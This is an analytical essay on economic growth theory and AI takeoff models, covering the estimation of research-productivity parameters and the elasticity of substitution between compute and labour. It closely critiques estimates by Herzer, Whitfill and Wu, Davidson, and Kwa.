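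Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, a review that appeared in a journal in 2022, counts 17 studies that tested the theories against each other. Nine favour the Schumpeterian theory, three the hybrid and one the semi-endogenous theory. Three contradict all of them, and the last counts against the semi-endogenous theory without supporting its rival. Herzer finds at least one serious flaw in every study, and several of the flaws favour the Schumpeterian side:

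- Many studies count patents as ideas. The US patent stock grew by 2.8% a year from 1980 to 2014, which should have raised output per worker by 4.3% a year, but output per worker grew by only 1.6%.
- Some studies fill gaps in the data on researchers by drawing lines between the known years. Herzer could find Ha and Howitt's figures in the source they cite only from 1979 onwards, and with gaps. Errors of this kind can hide a real connection between research effort and TFP.
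- Most studies measure research effort by spending and adjust it with a general price index, although researchers' pay may rise faster than other prices. With spending adjusted in this way, Herzer's own data support neither theory.
- The usual tests for stationarity need the analyst to choose how many past years to include. The share of American workers doing research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993. With one past year included, the standard test nevertheless classes this series as stationary. With four, it does not.

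The tripled share is the most persuasive evidence here because it needs no statistical test. Research intensity has risen for decades in the United States, and since 1981 in every other rich country Herzer examined, while TFP growth has not risen in any of them.

Herzer then ran his own tests on the United States and on 19 other OECD countries, using TFP and the number of full-time researchers from 1981 to 2014. Research intensity was not stationary, and TFP and researchers were cointegrated, as the semi-endogenous theory requires. He estimated λ at 0.129 and β at 0.344 for the United States, and λ at 0.012 and β at 0.07 for the other countries.

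His American β is a ninth of the one that Bloom and colleagues report, but dividing his λ of 0.129 by his β of 0.344 gives an r of 0.375, close to their 0.32. The values of r agree because steady growth determines only the ratio of λ to β, so any λ fits if β changes in proportion. Estimating λ separately requires changes in effort that are large and sudden enough for the response to be visible, and national statistics contain few of those. Estimates of λ in the studies that Herzer reviews range from below 0.04 to above 1.

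The economy's slow adjustment makes this worse. In the semi-endogenous theory, a rise in research intensity also speeds up growth, but only temporarily. Finding faster growth where research intensity is higher therefore doesn't refute the theory, as Herzer points out. If a burst of hiring lifts technology growth from its long-run rate of 1% a year to 2%, Jones's formula implies that half of the extra growth is gone after 13 years when β is 3.1. With Herzer's β of 0.344, that takes about 118 years, and it would be hard to distinguish such an effect from a permanent one with 34 years of data.

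National growth data also include the effect of foreign ideas. Jones warns that almost every country grows mainly on ideas from elsewhere, so the growth of Luxembourg or Singapore is a poor measure of its own researchers' productivity. This may be why Herzer's λ for the 19 other countries is so close to 0.

Industry data have not settled which growth theory is right. *Semi-endogenous versus fully endogenous growth theory* (Barcenilla-Visús, López-Pueyo and Sanaú-Villarroya, 2014) tested the theories industry by industry and claimed strong support for the semi-endogenous one, but Herzer reads its estimates as contradicting all of them. *Accounting for Productivity Growth* finds Schumpeterian growth in South Africa's chemicals, machinery, and basic iron and steel industries, but not in its other manufacturing industries.

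β is probably above 0 for whole economies. The main evidence is the rise in research intensity while growth stayed flat, and findings from single product lines. The formal tests add little because their results depend on the choice of data.

### Ten thousand years of growth

All of this evidence comes from a period of steady growth. American output per person has grown at a nearly constant rate since 1820, but Trammell and Korinek show that world output per person has grown faster and faster since 1500. They conclude that constant exponential growth "is not a fact of nature".

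Kremer (1993) explained the long acceleration with a feedback loop that resembles the one in takeoff models. Before industrialisation, better technology mostly increased the population rather than income per person. More people produced more ideas, which allowed the population to grow further. In the simplest version of his model, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the population grows hyperbolically. Kremer found roughly this pattern in population estimates going back a million years, until fertility fell in the twentieth century.

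This history might seem to show that r is above 1, but it doesn't. Suppose land earns a share s of output and income per person stays at subsistence level. Population is then proportional to A^(1/s), because each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the last. If the number of people having ideas is proportional to population, the law of motion becomes

Ȧ/A = k A^(λ/s − β)

In a farming economy, growth accelerates if r exceeds s, land's share. With s at a third, an r of 0.4 would have been enough to speed up growth for thousands of years, because doubling A would have raised the population eightfold. The same r would be far too low for a software explosion, because doubling A on a fixed stock of chips only doubles the number of AI researchers.

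Roodman (2020) fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In the median projection, output reaches infinity in 2047. Like Ord, he treated the infinity as a sign that the system is unstable rather than as a literal forecast.

The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a different shape in 2000. He described two million years of world output as a sequence of three modes of steady exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled roughly every quarter of a million years under hunting, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson took this as weak evidence that a new mode might begin within a century, with output doubling in a matter of days.

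A smooth hyperbola and Hanson's separate growth modes are hard to tell apart on rough data. If each mode multiplies output by 300 and the next grows 100 times as fast, the growth rate rises on average as output to the power 0.8, so a hyperbola with p = 1.8 follows the same average trend. The two give very different forecasts for the coming decades. On the hyperbola, the growth rate depends only on the size of the economy, so it should already be rising. With separate modes, growth stays at its industrial pace until somebody invents whatever starts the next mode, and past output gives little indication of when that will happen.

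Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2020 that the early data are too poor to support a hyperbola. Population figures for the distant past are close to guesses, and estimates of early output typically multiply them by an assumed income near subsistence. Without the figures from before 1500, the data show mostly one acceleration, around the Industrial Revolution. Both a hyperbola and a single switch from slow to fast exponential growth can fit that acceleration.

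One of Kremer's tests depends less on the early numbers. Rising seas separated several land masses around 10,000 BC. When Europeans renewed contact after 1500, the larger land masses had more advanced technology. Eurasia and Africa led, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, where the population had died out. This supports the idea that more people produce more ideas, but five cases are too few to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a series of steps.

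A hyperbola can also fit well for centuries and then fail. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to estimates of world population over about two thousand years and calculated that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The growth rate peaked within a decade of their paper because people had fewer children as they grew richer. World population is now a little over eight billion. They could not have foreseen this change from the population data up to 1960, because few people had been rich for most of that period.

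### How one past allows several futures

The same problem arises with the laws that economists fit to modern data. Suppose research effort has always grown by 4.5% a year and technology by 1.5%. At least three laws fit this history exactly. Two are semi-endogenous, one with λ = 1 and β = 3 and the other with λ = 0.1 and β = 0.3. The third is Schumpeterian, with λ = 1 and the number of product lines also growing by 4.5% a year.

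Now let research effort jump 1,000-fold and stay there. With A starting at 1, the laws predict:

| Law | A after 1 year | A after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, β = 3 | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| λ = 0.1, β = 0.3 | 1.03 | 1.3 |
| Schumpeterian, product lines unchanged | 3.3 million | about 10^65 |
| Schumpeterian, 1,000 times as many product lines | 1.02 | 1.2 |

The last two rows use the same equation and parameters but differ in how fast new product lines appear after the jump. Past data can't be used to estimate that speed, because effort and product lines always grew together.

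When the researchers are AI systems and effort grows with A, the order of the two semi-endogenous rows reverses. If growth starts at 100% a year and the number of chips is fixed, A is about 3.2 after five years with λ at 1 and β at 3.1. With Herzer's US estimates it is about 30, because each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by only 14%. In both cases r is about a third, so neither produces an explosion, but the difference would matter to a policymaker.

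Research effort will probably rise beyond its historical range if AI does the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that global research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Bloom and colleagues measured a 23-fold rise in American research effort over about eight decades, or four and a half doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse's ten-million-fold rise would be 23 doublings, and a law that fits the first four and a half may be badly wrong about the later ones.

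### From whole economies to AI software

β is probably positive for AI software too. In nearly every case that Bloom and colleagues could measure closely, steady percentage improvement took more and more research effort, and there is no obvious reason for software to be an exception. A takeoff model that sets β to exactly 0 therefore needs a special argument.

The size of β carries over much less well. Bloom and colleagues' figures for single technologies imply values of r from about 0.14 for corn to 5 for chip density, and the explosion threshold of 1 lies well inside that range. A modeller who compares AI software with chips would therefore forecast an explosion, while one who compares it with crops would not. Chips may seem the closer match because they and AI software both belong to computing and have both improved by tens of per cent a year or more, but this is only a hunch.

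Estimates of β also depend on the units of A. Jones notes that nobody observes ideas directly, so using TFP growth as the growth of ideas requires an assumption about how the two are related. Using transistor counts requires a similar assumption. If the usefulness of a chip rose only with the square root of its transistor count, usefulness would have grown half as fast as density, and β would be 0.4 instead of 0.2. In a takeoff model, A has to be in units of research labour, so that doubling A has the same effect as doubling the number of AI researchers. Neither TFP nor transistor count is in those units. Algorithmic efficiency comes closer, but reducing the compute needed to train a system doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to run it.

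Estimates for a single technology avoid two of the problems with national data, because researchers and results belong to the same field and nobody has to guess how many product lines the economy has. But these estimates can miss what a field borrows from others. Chip makers used advances in optics and chemistry that their own researchers did not make, and an estimate that omits those advances makes chip research look more productive than it was. AI companies draw on published work in the same way.

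Estimates made directly on AI software fall between those for the whole economy (about 1/3) and chip density (about 5). Cunningham and colleagues estimate 1, and Forethought's estimate is somewhat higher. These estimates are more relevant to a takeoff model than any from economic history, but steady growth again leaves λ almost undetermined, and the data cover far fewer years.

The estimates for AI software also depend on what counts as research effort. Bloom and colleagues could convert all spending into an equivalent number of graduates. An AI company spends heavily on computing power for experiments, and if its computing power grows faster than its staff, a modeller who counts only staff will underestimate the growth of effort and overestimate r.

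## Choosing how compute and labour combine

AI research takes cognitive labour, the thinking done by people or AI systems, and experiment compute, the chips used to test ideas. A takeoff model has to combine these inputs into one number, research effort R, for use in the law of motion. The shortcut R = C × A leaves out experiments, which matters because labour grows enormously in a software intelligence explosion while the number of chips stays the same.

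### Two formulas for research effort

Write K for experiment compute and L for cognitive labour. The Cobb-Douglas form is

R = K^γ L^(1−γ)

where the weight γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. A 1% rise in compute always raises research effort by about γ%, and a 1% rise in labour always raises it by about (1−γ)%. With equal weights, ten times as much labour gives √10, or about 3.2, times as much research effort.

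The CES form allows the effect of labour to change as labour grows:

R = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

If the elasticity of substitution is σ, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ% when researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. As σ approaches 1, ρ approaches 0 and the CES form becomes Cobb-Douglas. Under either formula, doubling both inputs doubles R. The parameter λ then accounts for any loss from duplicated work.

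Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) explains why AI research could be on either side. With more labour, a company could design and select its experiments more carefully and so need fewer of them. But sceptics of an intelligence explosion expect that ideas eventually need large, expensive tests, so extra researchers would mostly wait for chips.

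Suppose K and L both start at 1, the weights are equal, and only labour grows. Research effort is then multiplied by:

| Form | Labour × 2 | × 10 | × 1,000 | × 10 million | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2 (ρ = 0.5) | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | 2.5 million | none |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1, ρ = 0) | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | 3,200 | none |
| σ = 0.87 (ρ = −0.155) | 1.40 | 2.9 | 13 | 53 | about 87 |
| σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1) | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

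In the last row, ρ is −1, so the formula becomes R = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). With K at 1 and L at 1,000, this is 1/(0.5 + 0.0005), or 1.998. The labour term is so small that R depends almost entirely on compute. For any negative ρ, the labour term shrinks toward zero as L grows, so research effort can never exceed γ^(1/ρ) times K, which is the ceiling in the last column.

The value −0.155 is the median in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. With this value, the results are close to those of Cobb-Douglas after a tenfold rise in labour. After a ten-million-fold rise, the size that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect for research effort, the two forms differ by a factor of 60.

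The ceiling also depends on compute's weight, γ. At ρ = −0.155, the ceiling is 87 when γ is a half, 14 when γ is two-thirds and about 1,200 when γ is one-third. Cunningham and colleagues explain how to get γ from a company's budget. If the company minimises its costs and spends two-thirds of its research money on compute, a 1% rise in compute raises research effort by two-thirds of 1%. But a single year's budget can't be used to estimate σ, because it is compatible with any σ.

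### When full automation leads to an explosion

Whitfill and Wu work out what σ implies for a software intelligence explosion. They assume that somebody invents an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher, and that one copy takes an amount c of computing power to run. If a company still has H human researchers and uses computing power C to run AI ones, its cognitive labour is

L = H + AC/c

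They hold H, C and K fixed, so only the algorithms improve. As A rises, the AI researchers come to outnumber the humans so heavily that L is practically proportional to A. The effect on research effort depends on σ:

- **σ above 1.** The compute term becomes negligible next to the labour term, and R grows in proportion to A. The law of motion is then the same as without experiments, so growth is explosive if r exceeds 1.
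- **σ equal to 1.** R grows in proportion to A^(1−γ), so Ȧ grows in proportion to A^(1+(1−γ)λ−β). Growth is explosive if r exceeds 1/(1−γ). The threshold is 2 with equal weights, and 3 if compute has a weight of two-thirds.
- **σ below 1.** R cannot pass its ceiling, so the growth rate of A is at most a constant times A^(−β). It can rise without limit only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances.

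Whitfill and Wu think a negative β is fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

The same value of r can therefore lead to opposite forecasts. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Taken at face value, these are all high enough for an explosion if σ is above 1, but none is high enough under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights. If σ is below 1, an explosion is impossible for any positive β.

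Romer's law also stops guaranteeing a singularity if experiments and labour are complements. The growth rate instead levels off at a higher constant.

A company could raise the ceiling by moving chips from running AI researchers to running experiments, but only to the level it would reach if it used all its chips for experiments.

All three conditions describe the long run, when A is very large. Growth can still accelerate for a while when σ is below 1. At any moment, it accelerates if r × s exceeds 1, where s is the percentage by which research effort rises when labour rises by 1%. Under Cobb-Douglas, s always equals 1−γ, but when compute and labour are complements, s falls as labour grows. At ρ = −0.155 and equal weights, s starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.26 after a thousandfold rise in labour.

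Acceleration stops when r × s equals 1. With equal weights and r at least 2, labour has by then risen by a factor of (r−1)^(1/|ρ|). If r is 4 and ρ is −0.155, labour rises about 1,200-fold before growth starts to slow, but with λ at 1 the growth rate peaks at only 2.3 times its starting value. Under Cobb-Douglas, the same rise in labour would bring the growth rate to 5.9 times its starting value, and it would still be rising.

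Cunningham and colleagues do not choose a function. They think nobody understands how AI researchers differ from human ones well enough to write one down, so their condition uses only how much research effort currently responds to better AI. How long an acceleration lasts depends on how fast this response weakens, and forecasting that requires σ or something like it.

### Counting experiments instead of compute

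In the formulas so far, K is raw computing power. Whitfill and Wu point out that experiments may have to grow as the largest models grow, because a technique that works in a small model may fail in a big one. They therefore replace K with the number of experiments close to the size of the largest training run, the frontier:

E = xK/T

T is the computing power used to train frontier models, so K/T is the number of full-size training runs the company could do with its experiment compute. The factor x, which is at least 1, measures how much researchers gain by extrapolating from smaller runs. If K is three times T, the company can do three full-size experiments, or 3,000 experiments at a thousandth of the size if those are just as informative.

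This change reverses the conclusion that Whitfill and Wu draw from the history of four AI companies. They find that labour is a substitute for raw compute but a strong complement to frontier experiments. Compute has taken a growing share of the companies' spending. When an input's share of spending rises, the inputs are substitutes if its price has fallen relative to the other's, and complements if its price has risen. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, but frontier training runs have grown so quickly that the price of one frontier experiment has risen faster than pay.

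The change also affects forecasts. With hardware fixed, K and T are both constant. Better algorithms let a company do more with its experiment compute, but they make the frontier model more powerful in the same proportion. A therefore cancels out of the ratio, and E stays fixed unless x changes. If E and labour are complements, there is no explosion while E is fixed.

Davidson disagrees in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of AI capability. Labour and experiments then both grow in proportion to A. Since doubling both inputs doubles R, research effort also grows in proportion to A. The explosion condition is therefore r > 1 for every value of σ, even if labour and experiments are complements.

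The truth may lie in between. Better AI systems may learn more from smaller experiments, so that x rises in proportion to A^η, where η (eta) is between 0 and 1. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually grows in proportion to its slowest-growing input, here A^η, and an explosion requires r > 1/η. For example, if each doubling of A lets researchers learn as much from experiments that are 29% smaller, η is 0.5 and r has to exceed 2. At η = 0 no positive β gives an explosion, and at η = 1 the threshold is Davidson's. A modeller who picks raw compute, frontier experiments or fixed-capability experiments is choosing a value of η, usually without saying so.

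Evidence about η is thin and mixed. Davidson argues that frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were a tight bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a good argument against very strong complementarity but a weaker one against mild complementarity, because the number of researchers rose over the same period and could have offset the fall in experiments.

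On the other side, Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that algorithms for pretraining (the main training run on large amounts of text) have improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If an improvement helps only in big models, small experiments will miss it. But Cunningham and colleagues note that companies may have developed algorithms suited to big models because they expected more compute. If their compute stopped growing, they might look for different ones.

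Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, and that it is unclear whether they do.

### Kwa and Lifland on Cobb-Douglas

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a simplified version of the AI Futures Model with eight parameters instead of 33. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives his reasons for each simplification, including the use of Cobb-Douglas to combine labour and compute. The AI Futures Model uses CES and treats labour and compute as mild complements, although its plausible range for ρ includes 0, where CES becomes Cobb-Douglas.

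Kwa asked Eli Lifland, who helped build the larger model, why they had not simply used Cobb-Douglas. According to Kwa, Lifland answered that with Cobb-Douglas, progress would become infinite if compute went to infinity while labour stayed constant, which is implausible.

The first of Kwa's two replies is that this doesn't seem so implausible to him. He thinks developers with infinite compute could reach superintelligence in days to weeks, which he counts as a speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times. After that, they might take only months to develop algorithms that would take humans billions of years with today's compute.

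His speed-up before superintelligence is close to what Lifland's side assumes. With equal weights, the gains from compute and from labour have the same ceiling, and a ceiling of 100 corresponds to a ρ of −0.15 and one of 1,000 to −0.1. The two men disagree mainly about what happens once superintelligent systems have unlimited compute. No forecast has to cover that case, so their disagreement is a weak reason for choosing either form.

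Kwa's second reply is that the ratio of effective labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 during the period he models, so the choice of formula hardly affects his results. The calculations support this. When labour rises tenfold relative to compute, research effort rises 3.2-fold under Cobb-Douglas and 2.9-fold at ρ = −0.155. When labour rises a hundredfold, the increases are 10-fold and 6.7-fold. The choice matters most in Kwa's fastest runs, where automation adds AI coders faster than companies can add chips. In runs that reach 99% automation around 2034, the ratio stays close to its current value.

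This defence works only for the period before full automation. Kwa says his model forecasts when automation arrives and doesn't cover the takeoff afterwards. In a software intelligence explosion, compute is fixed and labour can grow by far more than a hundredfold. A takeoff model that used Kwa's formula would need a new argument for it.

Kwa's weights also limit the effect of labour. He gives labour between 12% and 35% of the combined exponents on labour and compute. Ignoring any further loss from duplicated work, a thousandfold rise in labour then multiplies research effort by between 2.3 and 11. Both figures are below the 13 that the CES form gives at ρ = −0.155 with equal weights, although the CES form puts a ceiling on research effort as labour grows and Kwa's does not.

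Lifland's objection raises the question of what a CES form implies about extra compute, and the implications are a problem for strong complements. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or at least a millionfold per decade. Suppose that experiment compute grew a millionfold in the past decade while the number of researchers grew a hundredfold, and that both inputs have equal weight today. At σ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers ten years ago would have raised research effort by about 0.005%. That can't be right, because AI companies were paying researchers high salaries at the time. At ρ = −0.155 (σ ≈ 0.87), the same doubling would have raised research effort by about 14%, which is plausible.

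If the input is raw compute, the historical evidence favours Cobb-Douglas, mild complements or substitutes. The argument is much weaker if the input is frontier experiments, because their number has not risen a millionfold and may have fallen.

### Do compute bottlenecks stop an explosion?

Researchers at Epoch AI argued for a bottleneck using economists' estimate that σ is 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which means a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar, they wrote, a software-only singularity would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

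In his Forethought note, Davidson calculates that at ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, AI progress could never be more than about six times faster than today, however many AI researchers a company had. He isn't sure how Epoch AI got from there to less than a tenfold improvement. One possible explanation is the condition r × s = 1. At ρ = −0.4, it implies that acceleration stops once labour has risen by a factor of (r−1)^2.5, which is less than ten for any r below 3.5.

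Davidson accepts the arithmetic but thinks that ρ is closer to 0 in AI research than in manufacturing. He reports that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15 and usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Over that range the formulas give similar results. When labour doubles, research effort rises by 46% at σ = 2 and by 33% at σ = 0.5. This is as good a reason to distrust Cobb-Douglas as to distrust the manufacturing figure, so it makes ρ more uncertain but doesn't support a higher estimate.

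Davidson also notes that estimates covering longer periods tend to find a higher ρ. Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because firms are stuck in the short run with production methods designed for their old mix of inputs, but in the long run they invent methods that suit the new one. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. That may be optimistic, because finding out which new methods work could take many experiments.

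Economic estimates describe the effect of hiring more workers, whereas an intelligence explosion would also make the workers smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if all researchers were as good as a company's top employee instead of its median one. In the CES formula, though, better researchers only increase L, which does not raise the ceiling on labour's contribution. Davidson's point is stronger if better researchers choose better experiments, because each unit of compute then produces more progress. The AI Futures Model multiplies the output of its CES function by research taste, the skill of deciding which experiments to run, so the ceiling does not apply to research taste.

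Davidson next argues that a company needs only one route to better AI that does not run into a compute limit. It might extrapolate from small experiments, improve the software around a model, or use AI systems to produce better training data. In CES, the weakest input limits research, but when several routes are available, progress depends on the strongest one. How much this helps depends on how far the routes that need little compute can go before they run out, which he does not estimate.

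He bases his own range for ρ on the maximum speed-up that each value implies. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited cognitive labour, such as stopping bad experiments early and optimising every part of the software, he finds a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. With equal weights, a maximum of 30 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.2, so he concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

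This range comes from a judgement about the maximum speed, converted into a value of ρ by assuming equal weights on compute and labour. Davidson calls the weight less important than ρ, but the conversion is sensitive to it. The same ceiling of 30 implies a ρ of −0.12 if compute has a weight of two-thirds, and −0.32 if its weight is one-third.

The curves in Davidson's range separate well before AI labour has grown 100,000-fold. At ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold rise in labour raises research effort 10-fold, against 32-fold under Cobb-Douglas. A 100,000-fold rise raises it 20-fold, against 316-fold. Davidson expects bottlenecks to matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold because he takes the curves to stay close together until then.

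He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40% despite compute bottlenecks. He defines it as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in under a year without more hardware. In their METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

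The ceiling provides a check on which values of ρ fit Davidson's definition. Suppose software efficiency triples each year at today's pace, λ is 1, and r is 4, far above the estimates that Chan and colleagues cite. At ρ = −0.2, progress can be at most 32 times as fast as today, and this maximum falls as ideas get harder to find. Even with unlimited AI labour from the first day, a hundredfold gain takes three months, a thousandfold gain takes just over six months, and the full 100,000-fold gain takes almost two years. If r is 2 instead, the full gain takes about 18 years.

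Davidson's view that the early stages could be fast therefore holds up. But for all the stages to finish within a year, ρ has to be above about −0.17 at r = 4 and −0.11 at r = 2, unless experiments need less compute as algorithms improve.

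## What data on AI labs say about substituting labour for compute

Epoch AI's researchers took their σ of 0.7 from manufacturing because they knew of "no good estimate of this key parameter" for AI research, in a passage that Forethought quotes. Whitfill and Wu then estimated it from data on four AI developers. Just over a year later, in September 2026, Whitfill and Wu co-wrote a review with Cunningham and other colleagues. The review names no other estimate based on AI companies and describes the findings of Whitfill and Wu's estimate as inconclusive.

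### How spending reveals σ

Nobody has a good measure of research effort, so Whitfill and Wu infer σ from how companies changed their mix of compute and labour as chips became cheaper relative to pay. If a company minimises its costs and its research effort follows the CES form, then

ln(K/L) = σ ln P + σ ln(γ/(1−γ))

Here K is research compute, L is the number of employees, and P is an employee's pay divided by the price of a unit of compute. The last term is constant as long as compute's weight γ stays the same, so plotting ln(K/L) against ln P should give a straight line with slope σ.

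Their other version, which uses frontier experiments (xK/T) in place of raw compute, adds training compute T to the equation:

ln(K/L) = σ ln P + (1−σ) ln T + constant

If σ is 0, compute per employee has to rise in proportion to training compute, regardless of prices. Both versions give each company its own constant, so only changes within a company over time affect the slope. Whitfill and Wu also assume that AI systems did none of the research before 2025, an assumption they consider safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

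### Where the numbers come from

The data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. Those ranges add up to 25 company-years, but the regressions use 27, and Whitfill and Wu do not explain the difference. DeepSeek contributes only one year-to-year change, so the results depend mostly on DeepMind and OpenAI.

| Quantity | Source | Main weakness |
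|---|---|---|
| Employees | PitchBook, a business-data company | mixes researchers with operations and product staff |
| Pay | accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018) | other years rest on job advertisements and salary websites |
| Price of compute | Epoch AI's data on chip rental | the mix of chips in each company is partly a guess |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's database of notable models | a year without a major release repeats the previous year's figure |
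| Research compute | one-third of training compute | the ratio comes from one press report about OpenAI in 2024 |

An error changes the slope only if it drifts over time, because the company's constant absorbs any error that stays the same from year to year. For example, if half of DeepMind's employees have always been researchers, counting all employees gives the same slope as counting only researchers.

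The method also assumes that companies can buy whatever they want at the listed price. US export controls limit which chips DeepSeek can buy, so the rental price probably understates what compute is worth to it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the chip market is not competitive, because Nvidia has such a large share, though they cite evidence that renting and owning cost about the same.

### Two estimates that disagree

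The raw-compute regression gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, when pay doubles relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises sixfold, and spending on compute triples relative to payroll.

The frontier-experiment regression gives a σ of −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, which would mean that companies use less of an input when it gets cheaper. The standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from 0, the value for perfect complements. Whitfill and Wu also calculate a larger standard error, 0.42, that allows for errors in the data. With it, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.7, which just reaches the manufacturing figure. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because standard errors of this kind tend to be too small with only four companies.

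Whitfill and Wu repeat both regressions with changes to the sample or the method:

| Version | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Price of compute calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Pay predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The estimate of 0.89 implies that labour and raw compute are mild complements, so the paper is wrong to describe its results as qualitatively similar throughout. With a standard error of 0.10, that estimate can't be distinguished from Cobb-Douglas, and neither can the 1.49, which has a standard error of 0.67. The finding that labour can easily replace raw compute therefore depends on how one prices compute and on the years before 2020.

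### What the one-third rule does

Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier-experiment estimate "could be badly wrong", because setting research compute to a third of training compute makes the number of frontier experiments constant. Substituting the rule into their equation shows how much it matters. If K = T/3, then ln K is ln T minus a constant, and ln T appears on both sides. Rearranging gives

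ln L = σ ln T − σ ln P + constant

With research compute eliminated, the equation is a regression of headcount on training compute and relative prices, and it contains no data on how many experiments companies ran. Whitfill and Wu take σ from the price term. Their estimate of −0.10 therefore means that, at a given level of training compute, a company had about 0.1% more employees when pay was 1% higher relative to the price of compute.

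A cost-minimising company should have fewer employees in that case. But these companies were growing fast while chips got cheaper relative to people, so an estimate near or below zero was likely whatever the true σ. If a company had never changed its headcount, the regression would have returned exactly 0.

The rearranged equation also shows that σ can't be 0 if the one-third rule holds. If σ were 0, neither training compute nor prices would affect headcount, so it should have stayed constant. But headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024, according to Whitfill and Wu's own estimates, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. In the regression, most of that growth has to come from the training-compute term, whose coefficient should also equal σ. Whitfill and Wu publish only the price coefficient, but the training-compute coefficient would have given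 a second estimate of σ, probably a higher one.

To illustrate with round numbers, suppose that each year training compute grows 4.5-fold, headcount doubles, and pay rises by 40% relative to the price of compute. The raw-compute equation then gives a σ of 2.4, close to the published 2.58. Under the same assumptions, the price of a frontier experiment rises 3.2-fold a year relative to pay, and σ must be about 0.6 to explain the doubling of headcount. The one-third rule therefore does not by itself force σ to zero, and it makes labour and compute much weaker complements than Whitfill and Wu report.

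If the ratio of research compute to training compute changes over time, both estimates move:

| Ratio of research to training compute | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 0.35 | 1.2 |
| Falls 20% a year | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Constant | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Rises 50% a year | 3.6 | 0.25 |
| Doubles every year | 4.5 | 0 |

In the first row the conclusions are reversed, with labour a complement to raw compute and a substitute for frontier experiments.

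The one-third figure is probably far too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments, with similar ratios at Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* also finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final runs. On the OpenAI estimate, the ratio of experiment compute to training compute would be about 9 instead of a third, though the press report may have counted many experiments as training.

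An error of a factor of 27 would not matter if it had been constant, because the regressions depend on the trend in the ratio since 2014. Nobody has published that trend. If Davidson is right that the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years, the truth would lie in one of the upper rows.

The one-third rule also undermines Whitfill and Wu's test of which version is right. They argue that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the price coefficient, but it does. However, training compute is, apart from a constant, the numerator of the quantity the regression explains, so adding it would almost certainly change the coefficient whichever version were true. Unsurprisingly, for the same reason, the frontier-experiment regression accounts for 98% of the variation.

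### New prices or new technology

Both regressions also assume that compute's weight γ never changed, a harder problem that better company records would not fix. If researchers discovered around 2020 that big experiments were more informative than they had thought, companies would have bought more compute per employee even at unchanged prices. Economists call such a shift in the relative value of inputs biased technical change. If chips got cheaper at the same time, the regressions would attribute the whole rise in compute per employee to price and overestimate σ.

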